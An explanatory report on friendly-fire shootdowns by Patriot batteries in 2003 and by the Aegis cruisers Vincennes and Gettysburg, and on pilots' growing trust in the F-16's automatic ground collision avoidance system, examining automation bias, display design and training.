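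Accounts differ on what happened next. Central Command found that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer running the battle there, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. Returning the launchers to ready therefore started an automatic engagement. Riggs's sources also describe an order to bring up the launchers, not to fire. If they and Hawley are right, the battery fired without anyone deciding that it should. The question is hard to settle because none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

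The missiles flew towards a target that did not exist. According to Hawley, the missile's own seeker, which switches on near the end of the flight, found the F-18 instead. The screens showed that a ballistic missile had been destroyed, and the crews were jubilant until they learned they had hit the F-18.

Pressing one button in the control station would have brought up data showing whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The Patriots launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also showed the second F-18 in White's flight as a missile. That crew had orders to launch but had more time. It did not fire, and Riggs's sources say its officers waited to examine the data.

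### The Army Research Laboratory's review

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air and missile defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the branch had got into this position. Hawley and colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading the official inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. They ran no experiment, and Hawley had been predicting this kind of failure since 1992, so their conclusions warrant some caution. But the Army's own board of inquiry made many of the same criticisms.

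The review traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and expected operators to handle the rest, much as Bainbridge described in process plants. They paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. When tests showed that the software misclassified targets, developers assumed operators would compensate, but nobody tested that assumption.

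The Army encouraged crews to trust the machine. The review quotes a description of this culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of what the Army's board called "rote drills", so crews could master a procedure without learning when not to use it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and Hawley writes that after 1991 it had reduced the training and experience of its crews. According to an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the sky. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

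Hawley and colleagues diagnosed automation bias, a term that fits but can make the crews sound more careless than they were. Operators need some evidence against a label to distrust it, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little. The computer labeled the aircraft a missile, the aircraft did not answer, and headquarters was hard to reach. In Lee and See's terms, the crews also lacked a sound basis for their trust, because the Army had not told them how the system had performed in tests.

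Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because the identification failures left them so little time and information. Ding mainly blames the way the Army bought the software. Developers fixed the requirements early and left testing with users until the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. The test results that the Army ignored strongly support this view. Still, the southern battery shows that a crew could catch such an error when it had time. Better training would probably have helped the battery crew that shot down the Tornado more than the one that shot down the F-18, because the first had perhaps a minute to decide and the second had only seconds.

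### Boredom, panic and vigilance

Vane's request began with an email about how to produce vigilance at the right moment in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had worked on the boredom part of that problem since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour.

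In 2003, Patriot's computer mislabeled friendly aircraft as missiles, and both crews noticed the symbols and responded quickly. The crews lacked the time or information to question the label, or weren't in the habit of doing so. Mackworth's task, which resembles watching a radar screen for a faint signal, is a poor model of these failures because a perfectly vigilant operator would have seen the same wrong symbol.

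The out-of-the-loop problem better describes Vane's minute of panic. Hawley describes crews scrambling to work out what was happening after hours in which the machine had run without their input. An operator who has followed each friendly flight all night might know that two Tornados are due home at about this time, while one who has only waited for an alarm has to find that out after it sounds. Shorter shifts would help with vigilance but would not give a crew this knowledge, especially if the crew's link to headquarters is poor.

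### When most "hostile" labels are wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), in *Patriot System Performance*, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. With about 60 Patriot batteries deployed, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The board concluded that even a very low failure rate could lead to a shootdown.

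This is the same problem as the depot drone's false alerts, but on a much larger scale. Suppose Patriot batteries check friendly aircraft a million times and mistakenly label them "hostile" once in every 100,000 checks. If they also label all nine real missiles correctly, they produce 19 "hostile" labels, 10 of them wrong. The table shows how these numbers change with the error rate.

| Errors in looks at friendly aircraft | Friendly aircraft labelled "hostile" | Real missiles labelled "hostile" | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong |
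|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

In the middle row, the software correctly identifies friendly aircraft 99.999% of the time, yet more than half of its "hostile" labels are wrong. A crew that knew only the first figure would have good reason to trust the system.

The real ratio was even worse for anti-radiation missiles. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that Iraq fired none at coalition ground systems during the war. Every target labeled as an anti-radiation missile was therefore mislabeled, however accurate the software. The Tornado's crew could not have known this on the third day of air strikes, but the people who programmed the criteria could have narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was likely to have, as the RAF inquiry recommended.

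A crew might still be right to fire when a label is probably wrong. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect missiles with chemical warheads around Karbala, where White was later flying. If there is a 47% chance that such a missile is about to land among thousands of soldiers, waiting may be the worse choice. But the example does show that the label alone is a poor reason to skip a check that takes a few seconds.

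The example also treats each look as independent, but real errors came in clusters. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, yet Patriot units fired on only two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. Some of those tracks may never have looked threatening enough to shoot at, but crews must have rejected many of them. Human supervision evidently caught some errors, but not all.

### Hawley and the Army's board on who was at fault

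An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence at the time to abort the engagement of the F-18 after launch, and recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for failing to do so. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. It is unclear what became of the recommendation. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the command's inquiry had found violations of launch procedures.

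The case for blaming the director looks weak. The director may not have meant to fire at all, and would have had only seconds to notice the launch, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and abort. A reprimand would also not have fixed the ambiguous order or the false tracks.

Hawley goes further and argues that it is in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The events of 2003 only partly support this, because the southern battery did supervise its system successfully. According to Riggs's sources, the battery that shot down White's aircraft also held its fire the next day, when its screen showed 15 missiles at once and it had lost contact with the command centre. Its officers no longer trusted the system, and the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. But if the missiles had been real, the same distrust could have been disastrous.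 Reliable supervision seems unreasonable to expect when a crew has only seconds and gets all its information from the machine it is supposed to check, but more reasonable when the crew has more time and an independent source of information.

### Mass attacks and the dangerous middle ground

The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more involvement and control. That would have suited the 2003 war, which involved nine missiles in a month, but the board acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design. If 20 missiles arrived within a minute and a crew needed ten seconds to approve each shot, the crew could approve only six, and the other 14 missiles would get through. Hawley supports automatic fire in such an attack and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a failure by holding it back.

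Hawley calls the region between manual control and full, reliable automation a "dangerous middle ground," where people must still step in but the automation leaves them poorly prepared to do so. Patriot could leave the middle ground by becoming reliable enough to work alone, which Hawley did not expect soon, or by returning to manual control, which would make it useless against a mass attack.

A more practical option is to match the mode to the threat, such as by requiring approval to fire on anything that might be an aircraft and allowing automatic fire only during a large ballistic missile attack. This would have protected the Tornado only if the crew had questioned the system's classification before approving. It might not have protected the F-18, since the system had classified its target as a ballistic missile. Someone would also have to recognise a mass attack in time to switch modes,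 and could mistake 15 false tracks on a screen for one.

Requiring human control does not solve this problem by itself. For about 20 years, Hawley writes, air defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Officials considered it met if someone was sitting at the controls. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

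### What changed after 2003

The first change came after the loss of the F-18, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific permission for each shot, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get it. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

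In response to the Tornado's silent IFF failure, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF with a control authority after take-off.

The Army added a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent before the system fires. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from fully automated engagement. Commanders had tried to achieve the same thing by keeping launchers on standby, but Weapon Safe does not rely on an order that could mean either "prepare" or "fire".

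The Army also tried a larger command post at battalion level, because two people in a truck could not build an adequate picture of the airspace. In 2006 it tested the command post together with software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley's team found that crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent.

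Training proved harder to change than equipment. The Defense Science Board had asked for exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, warned that adding the faults of 2003 to the drills would not be enough, since the next faults might be different. Crews had to learn to recognise that something was wrong without coming to distrust all of the system's output. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built around difficult cases and expert instructors. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method.

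Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

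There is little later evidence. In *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, Newdick (2026) mentions a claim that a Patriot shot down one of Ukraine's first F-16s because units had failed to coordinate. Newdick wrote the article on 2 March 2026, the day the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait to apparent friendly fire. All six crew members survived. Newdick saw an eerie similarity to the two shootdowns of 2003, but the cause was not yet known, so the similarity is not evidence that Patriot or its supervision had failed again.

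## Two Aegis cruisers that fired on the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2024

The Patriot battery that shot down Lieutenant White's F-18 was in automatic mode and may have fired without anyone deciding that it should. The captains of two US Navy cruisers did decide to fire, but on the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In December 2024 the USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group and narrowly missed a second. Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar, computers and missile launchers.

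### What Aegis shows and what people decide

An Aegis crew works in the combat information center, a darkened room full of consoles. The radar can follow many objects at once, and the computer gives each one a track number and draws it as a symbol with a line showing its course and speed. According to *Machine Failing*, Aegis can also match weapons to targets and, at its highest levels of automation, run the whole sequence from tracking to firing.

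*Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) describes the displays on the *Vincennes*. The captain and senior officers watched four map-like screens, each 42 inches square, that could show an aircraft's position and speed but not its current altitude. Someone had to read the altitude at a console and compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

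Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft either. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of Fogarty's report that identification was still "a matter for human judgment". The crew had to judge the type from clues such as where the aircraft had taken off, whether it answered the radio and which IFF code it sent. Mode II codes are military, while airliners and some military aircraft use Mode III. The captain then decided whether to fire, and turned a key to do so.

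### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz. Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and the *Vincennes* shot it down seven minutes later.

Soon after the airliner took off, an operator on the *Vincennes* picked up a civilian IFF code and, briefly, a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The military signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The operator had set the equipment to receive replies from the distance of the airfield, and this setting did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. According to *The Fog of War*, a Navy historian's account (Cox, 2018), a sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the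 flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the identification.

The ship radioed warnings and got no answer. Cox counts seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies. The pilot was busy talking to controllers for much of the flight.

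When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, Captain Will Rogers told his headquarters that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. He waited at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. In the last minute, a petty officer responsible for passing on information about air tracks reported over the ship's voice circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Rogers turned the key, and the missiles left 17 seconds later. They hit the airliner 21 seconds after that.

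The ship's data tapes contradict much of what Rogers had heard.

| | What the tapes recorded | What officers told Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Civilian | Military, matching an Iranian F-14 |
| Route | Inside a civil airway 20 miles wide | Off its route and moving to attack |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending quickly |

In its first public statements, the Pentagon repeated the false claim that the aircraft was descending. Crowe said it had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' later article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

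### Expectation, display design and stress

The crew expected an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Standing instructions also required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner started its flight with a hostile label. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what they are seeing may ignore or misread data that doesn't fit. This is a good explanation of why the crew kept the F-14 label, but a weaker one of why anyone reported a descent, since an F-14 at the airliner's real altitude could still have attacked.

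The system's design offers a more specific explanation. In Cox's account, Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then matched it to a track from the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate, and adopted the frigate's number for it, 4131. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. *Machine Failing* treats this account as possible rather than certain, and mentions that somebody may instead have misread the airliner's falling distance as a falling altitude. If the number did change, Aegis did not alert the crew. In either case, the word "climbing" or "descending" beside the airliner's symbol would have made the mistake easier to catch.

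Stress made people less likely to check. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and Rogers had ordered a sharp turn at 30 knots that sent loose objects flying around the room. By the end the petty officer was shouting. The officer who passed the report of a descent on to Rogers had the aircraft's true altitude on his console but did not look at it. He said later that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him.

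The *Sides* provides a rough comparison. Its captain, David Carlson, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. He pointed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter react, but the aircraft did not. His own radar showed a steady climb, so he concluded that it was an airliner. A crew could therefore hear the false label and still identify the aircraft correctly. But the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and had different equipment, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of stress from the effect of the displays. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* reported that radar on the frigate *Montgomery*, which was in the battle, also showed the airliner level or climbing. Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with Aegis, had better information than he did.

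It is unclear how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe noted that Rogers heard it only 20 to 30 seconds before deciding whether to fire, and doubted that it settled the question. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems a little stronger, because Rogers had already held his fire once when a piece of evidence did not fit an attack, and a report that the aircraft was still climbing would have been another such piece.

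### How a whole crew lost the picture

In a combat information center, situation awareness is spread among many people, who share most of their information by voice. The *Vincennes*'s consoles showed the aircraft's correct altitude, but the altitude reported over the voice circuit was wrong. Rogers was watching the boats on his large screen, so he relied on the voice reports for the aircraft's altitude.

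A large crew should be good at catching one person's mistake, but only if its members check for themselves. Three other sailors supported the report of a descent, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached that conclusion independently. Their agreement may have added no new evidence, as with the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile.

Rogers had also unknowingly weakened a check by moving his best air-defence officer to a seat near his own, to advise him directly. A less experienced officer, who had learned the job only by doing it, took over supervising the air tracks, and as a result nobody effectively checked the reports before they reached the adviser. Crist called the move a sound tactical decision whose effect Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen.

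### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The *Gettysburg* had the newest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), and directed air defence for the group of ships around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The group had just attacked the Houthi movement in Yemen, which responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Marine Corps Times dates what followed to 11:25 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time on 21 December, while the Navy uses the local date, 22 December.

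Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have shown the *Gettysburg*'s crew which aircraft were American. Link 16 is a data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. The investigation that the Navy released in December 2025 found that both systems had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of IFF faults, which included old data that stayed on the screen and replies that the system failed to match with other tracking data. On the night of the shootdown, Link 16 was down for about three hours and came back just after 9 p.m.

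The crew also understood the strike plan poorly. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had no part in planning the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The captain was surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships.

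As those jets came home, a new team took over in the combat information center. Nobody had told them that the IFF was faulty. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having equipment trouble. According to Marine Corps Times, people on the *Gettysburg* believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

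The *Gettysburg* fired at the first jet, a tanker that was about to land on the carrier. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just in time. About a minute later, the ship fired at the second jet, which had recently refuelled from the first. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed behind the aircraft and fell into the sea. The ship's crew also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

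Someone had already called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A legal officer on the carrier group's staff had also noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown an enemy missile. Yet the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Other people did call for one, The War Zone reports, but the people they were calling ignored them or didn't hear them. The investigation found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot, but the two shots were only about a minute apart, so the admiral would have had to recognise the mistake almost at once. The long delay is more troubling for the third jet, because only the crew's own decision not to fire protected it.

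### What silence from an aircraft means

Investigators blamed the misidentification partly on "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This is over-trust in a data link and a sensor rather than in a machine that makes decisions.

The mistake matters because an object's failure to answer IFF is weaker evidence that it is a missile when the IFF is faulty. Suppose that half of the unidentified objects approaching a ship are friendly jets and half are enemy missiles, which never answer IFF. If IFF identifies 95% of friendly jets, then among 100 jets and 100 missiles, 5 jets and all 100 missiles will be silent, so a silent object is 95% likely to be a missile. If the IFF has failed completely, all 200 are silent, and the chance is only 50%. The table also gives the results for a crew that believes nearly all its own aircraft have landed and so expects nine in ten approaching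 objects to be missiles.

| Friendly jets that IFF identifies | Chance that a silent object is a missile, if half are missiles | The same chance, if nine in ten are missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |
| None | 50% | 90% |

In the middle column, learning that the IFF is broken gives the crew a strong reason to wait, but in the last column it makes little difference. If the *Gettysburg*'s crew really believed that all its aircraft had landed, telling the new team about the IFF might not have been enough to save the jets. The team would also have needed to know that the jets were still in the air.

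The *Vincennes* crew similarly mistook the airliner's silence on the radio for a sign of hostile intent, although they had sent most of their warnings on a military frequency. Silence is useful evidence only if a friendly aircraft would probably have heard the warning and been able to answer.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the *Gettysburg*'s crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. On the *Vincennes*, the officer advising Rogers would have done better to rely more on his ship's technology, because the altitude on his console was right. But the military IFF code, which also came from the ship's equipment, was wrong. A general instruction to trust the system less would have helped with the IFF code but hurt with the altitude. Both crews lacked a way to tell which readings were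 reliable at that moment.

Both captains were in the loop, but their approval was not an independent check because they relied on the same mistaken picture as their crews. The same would be true if the mistaken picture came from an AI-written intelligence summary.

### How the inquiries judged the two captains

Both captains had a badly wrong picture of the situation. Fogarty concluded that Rogers, whose decision killed people, had acted prudently given the information he used and the time he had. The *Gettysburg* investigators called the captain's decision, which killed no one, "neither reasonable nor prudent".

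Fogarty judged Rogers by what his crew had told him, but the later investigators judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain by the "totality of information available", including information he had not taken in. By the later standard, Rogers's decision would also look wrong, because his ship's consoles showed an aircraft climbing along a civil airway.

Time accounts for part of the difference. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. By contrast, Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the *Gettysburg* shootdown. The Washington Times (2025) also mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly.

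However, Rogers was partly responsible for having so little time. Cox writes that Rogers had chased the Iranian boats into Iran's territorial waters, against standing orders, after one of them fired near his ship's helicopter. The Pentagon left this out of the first published version of the report. Some captains nearby thought his aggressiveness had got him into trouble. Nobody on the *Vincennes* faced discipline, and Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

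The *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, handed over command at a ceremony in January 2025. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) describes this as the end of his tour. The Navy said it had taken "accountability actions" but would not say what they were.

### Ding's procurement argument against the Navy's findings

Ding mainly blames the Patriot shootdowns on the way the Army bought the software. Ding also argues that investigators of military accidents generally don't look back far enough, because most decisions that affect safety come early, when contractors and procurement officials write down what the software must do.

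For the *Vincennes*, the main evidence is a 1970s dispute at RCA, which developed Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Managers objected that the screen had little room, crews already had too much to read, and the radar might not measure the change accurately. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for it. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed RCA's written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours, and the officers who advised the company had not operated such systems.

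Jaffe was recalling these events almost 50 years later, but other evidence supports his account. Crowe recommended in 1988 that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, had been examining tests of Aegis before the shootdown. It found that crews could predict roughly when a test threat would come, its direction and its type. A crew trained to expect such predictable threats would have had little practice at telling an airliner from a fighter in the middle of another battle.

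An altitude indicator might not have saved Flight 655, because Rogers had his screen set to follow the boats and his adviser did not look at the altitude already available to him. The indicator would probably have helped someone in the room notice the mistake, but that person would also have had to make themselves heard.

Ding also notes that Fogarty's report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. The Navy's public account of the *Gettysburg* has a similar emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake. It does not mention faulty equipment.

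Yet on the day of the release, Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem involved Aegis software and affected the fleet, not just this ship. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. Training the *Gettysburg*'s crew would not have repaired that software, which supports Ding's view that the causes of such accidents extend beyond the crew. It remains unclear whether anyone knew about the fault before the ship sailed. There is no public evidence of ignored test results like those for Patriot, so the *Gettysburg* is a weaker example of Ding's theory.

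The investigators also had good reasons to emphasise the crew. People on the ship knew the IFF kept failing, and the outgoing team could have told its replacements. A crew that had practised more with the carrier's aircraft might have known two jets were still returning. Briefing the replacements and practising more could have worked even with bad software, and would also help with faults nobody has found yet.

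Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, put some of the blame on himself, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up from the carrier group's equipment problems and lack of proficiency. His account is better than one that blames only the software or only the crew, since either a working IFF or a well-practised crew might have been enough to protect the jets. The group had planned to train together at sea for ten days before the deployment, but the Navy cut this to two because it was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast.

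## The fighter-jet system that takes control to prevent a crash

While the Patriot crews of 2003 relied too much on their machine, many US Air Force pilots did not want the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes the controls from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation accidents, the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community". Engineers had been developing it since at least 1983, but it did not reach F-16 squadrons until September 2014. Within about four years of that, almost all the pilots in a large field study trusted it.

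Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, attributes 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some pilots faint because a hard turn at high speed drains blood from the brain. Others lose track of which way is up or are concentrating on a target.

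### How the system works

Auto-GCAS runs in the background during a flight. Its computer predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It also works out whether the jet could still climb away if it started to recover now. The computer takes control only when the time to recover has almost run out. It then rolls the jet until the wings are level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and hands control back once the danger has passed.

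The pilot can override the manoeuvre, which formally puts the pilot on the loop. But an unconscious pilot can't override it, and a disoriented one may not know there is a reason to. The pilot's earlier decision about whether to leave the system switched on matters more.

According to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, the system takes control 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. Earlier efforts used height above the ground as the threshold, which works less well. For example, a jet diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots would use about 1,600 feet of height in a 5-g pull-up and lose another 900 feet in 1.5 seconds, so the system would have to act at about 2,500 feet, or a little higher if the jet also had to roll upright. An alarm that sounded whenever a jet was below 2,500 feet would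 catch this dive, but it would also sound continuously for a pilot flying safely at 500 feet over flat desert.

The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The failure rate was probably below 0.2% if those recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, but they may not have been, since the testers chose the conditions.

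### Why preventing the crash comes third

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision.

Doing no harm comes first because pilots have good reason to fear a machine that could cause a crash. An unexpected pull-up, for example, could send the jet into another flying beside it. The ranking implies that the system should do nothing when its data are doubtful, since that leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system.

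The second priority is a response to nuisance alarms. Older F-16s had a system that warned the pilot to pull up but did not touch the controls. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, recalls that it usually worked, though often late, and that it gave nuisance alarms and false calls to pull up. Lyons and colleagues note that a warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and that even an alert pilot may misunderstand it or make the wrong manoeuvre. Taking control solves the problems Lyons and colleagues describe, but it makes a false alarm much worse, because a pilot can ignore a needless warning during an attack, while a needless pull-up ruins the attack.

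The designers therefore had to find out when a takeover would stop being a nuisance. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The time between the pilots' comfort limit and the last moment at which the jet could still clear the ground, called the "nuisance budget", was 1.5 seconds. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto-GCAS does not act sooner than they would.

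Preventing crashes is the system's lowest priority because pilots can switch it off, and then it prevents nothing. Suppose it prevents 98 of every 100 crashes, roughly what its designers aimed for, and every pilot leaves it on. A more cautious version that acted a second earlier might prevent all 100. But if its needless pull-ups led one pilot in ten to switch it off, it would prevent only about 90, assuming those pilots were as likely to crash as the others. It would do worse than the original if more than 2% of pilots switched it off.

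### What 15 test pilots thought of it

Before the system reached the squadrons, Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led a study of the people who had developed and tested it. His team surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, watched test missions and went to the pilots' conferences and social events. The team then looked for common themes in what the pilots said.

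Lyons and colleagues report that false alarms mattered most to the pilots. Pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work in tests and it used a manoeuvre they knew from training. They liked a pair of chevrons on the cockpit display that move towards each other as the ground gets closer and meet when the system takes over, so a takeover did not surprise them.

Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how their trust compared with the system's capability, at first and later. Most had trusted it too little at first and ended slightly below the line where trust matches capability. They called this remaining doubt healthy scepticism and said that test pilots learn it in training. The graph is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the pilots judged both their trust and the system's capability themselves. A pilot who was wrong about what the system could do might still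 have drawn a point on the line.

The researchers also asked how much automation the pilots would accept, using Sheridan's ten levels. Most (64%) were comfortable with level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person. The pilots with the least experience of Auto-GCAS chose the lowest levels. Fighter pilots evidently would accept losing control in some circumstances, although people who had worked on the system, some for years, were likely to think well of it.

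Other obstacles had little to do with the system's performance. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashes into the ground weed out weak pilots, so a good pilot would not need protection. Several test pilots said that Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but did not mention themselves. But according to Air Force Reserve Command, Major Aaron George, a test pilot, died in a crash into the ground in 2001, in a jet without the system. There were also rumours that Auto-GCAS did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it installed.

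To persuade decision makers and pilots to accept the system, its supporters presented it as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety, because combat equipment tends to get funded first. The test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did.

### Three years with the F-16 squadrons

Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, then worked with Ho and others to study the system as it entered service. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) lists bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea among the first the researchers planned to visit. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of results from the surveys and interviews.

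| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Level of trust | Share who had experienced a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied widely, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it off. Others switched it off to fly in formation or to inspect another jet up close for battle damage. The system also had many early errors. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots kept their trust partly by attributing these errors to the hardware. This was reasonable if the hardware was at fault, since a technician can repair it and the reasoning behind the takeovers remains sound. If the software was at fault, the same explanation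 would have led pilots to trust the system too much. Lyons noted that this made technical information about the cause important.

The turning point came when the system saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn. The jet's display camera recorded the dive, the automatic recovery, and the student waking up and joining in the pull-up. By the third year the video had become, in Lyons's words, "kind of legendary". Pilots had also started to practise with a related function that lets a disoriented pilot start the recovery by pressing a switch, which made the manoeuvre familiar to pilots who had never experienced a real takeover.

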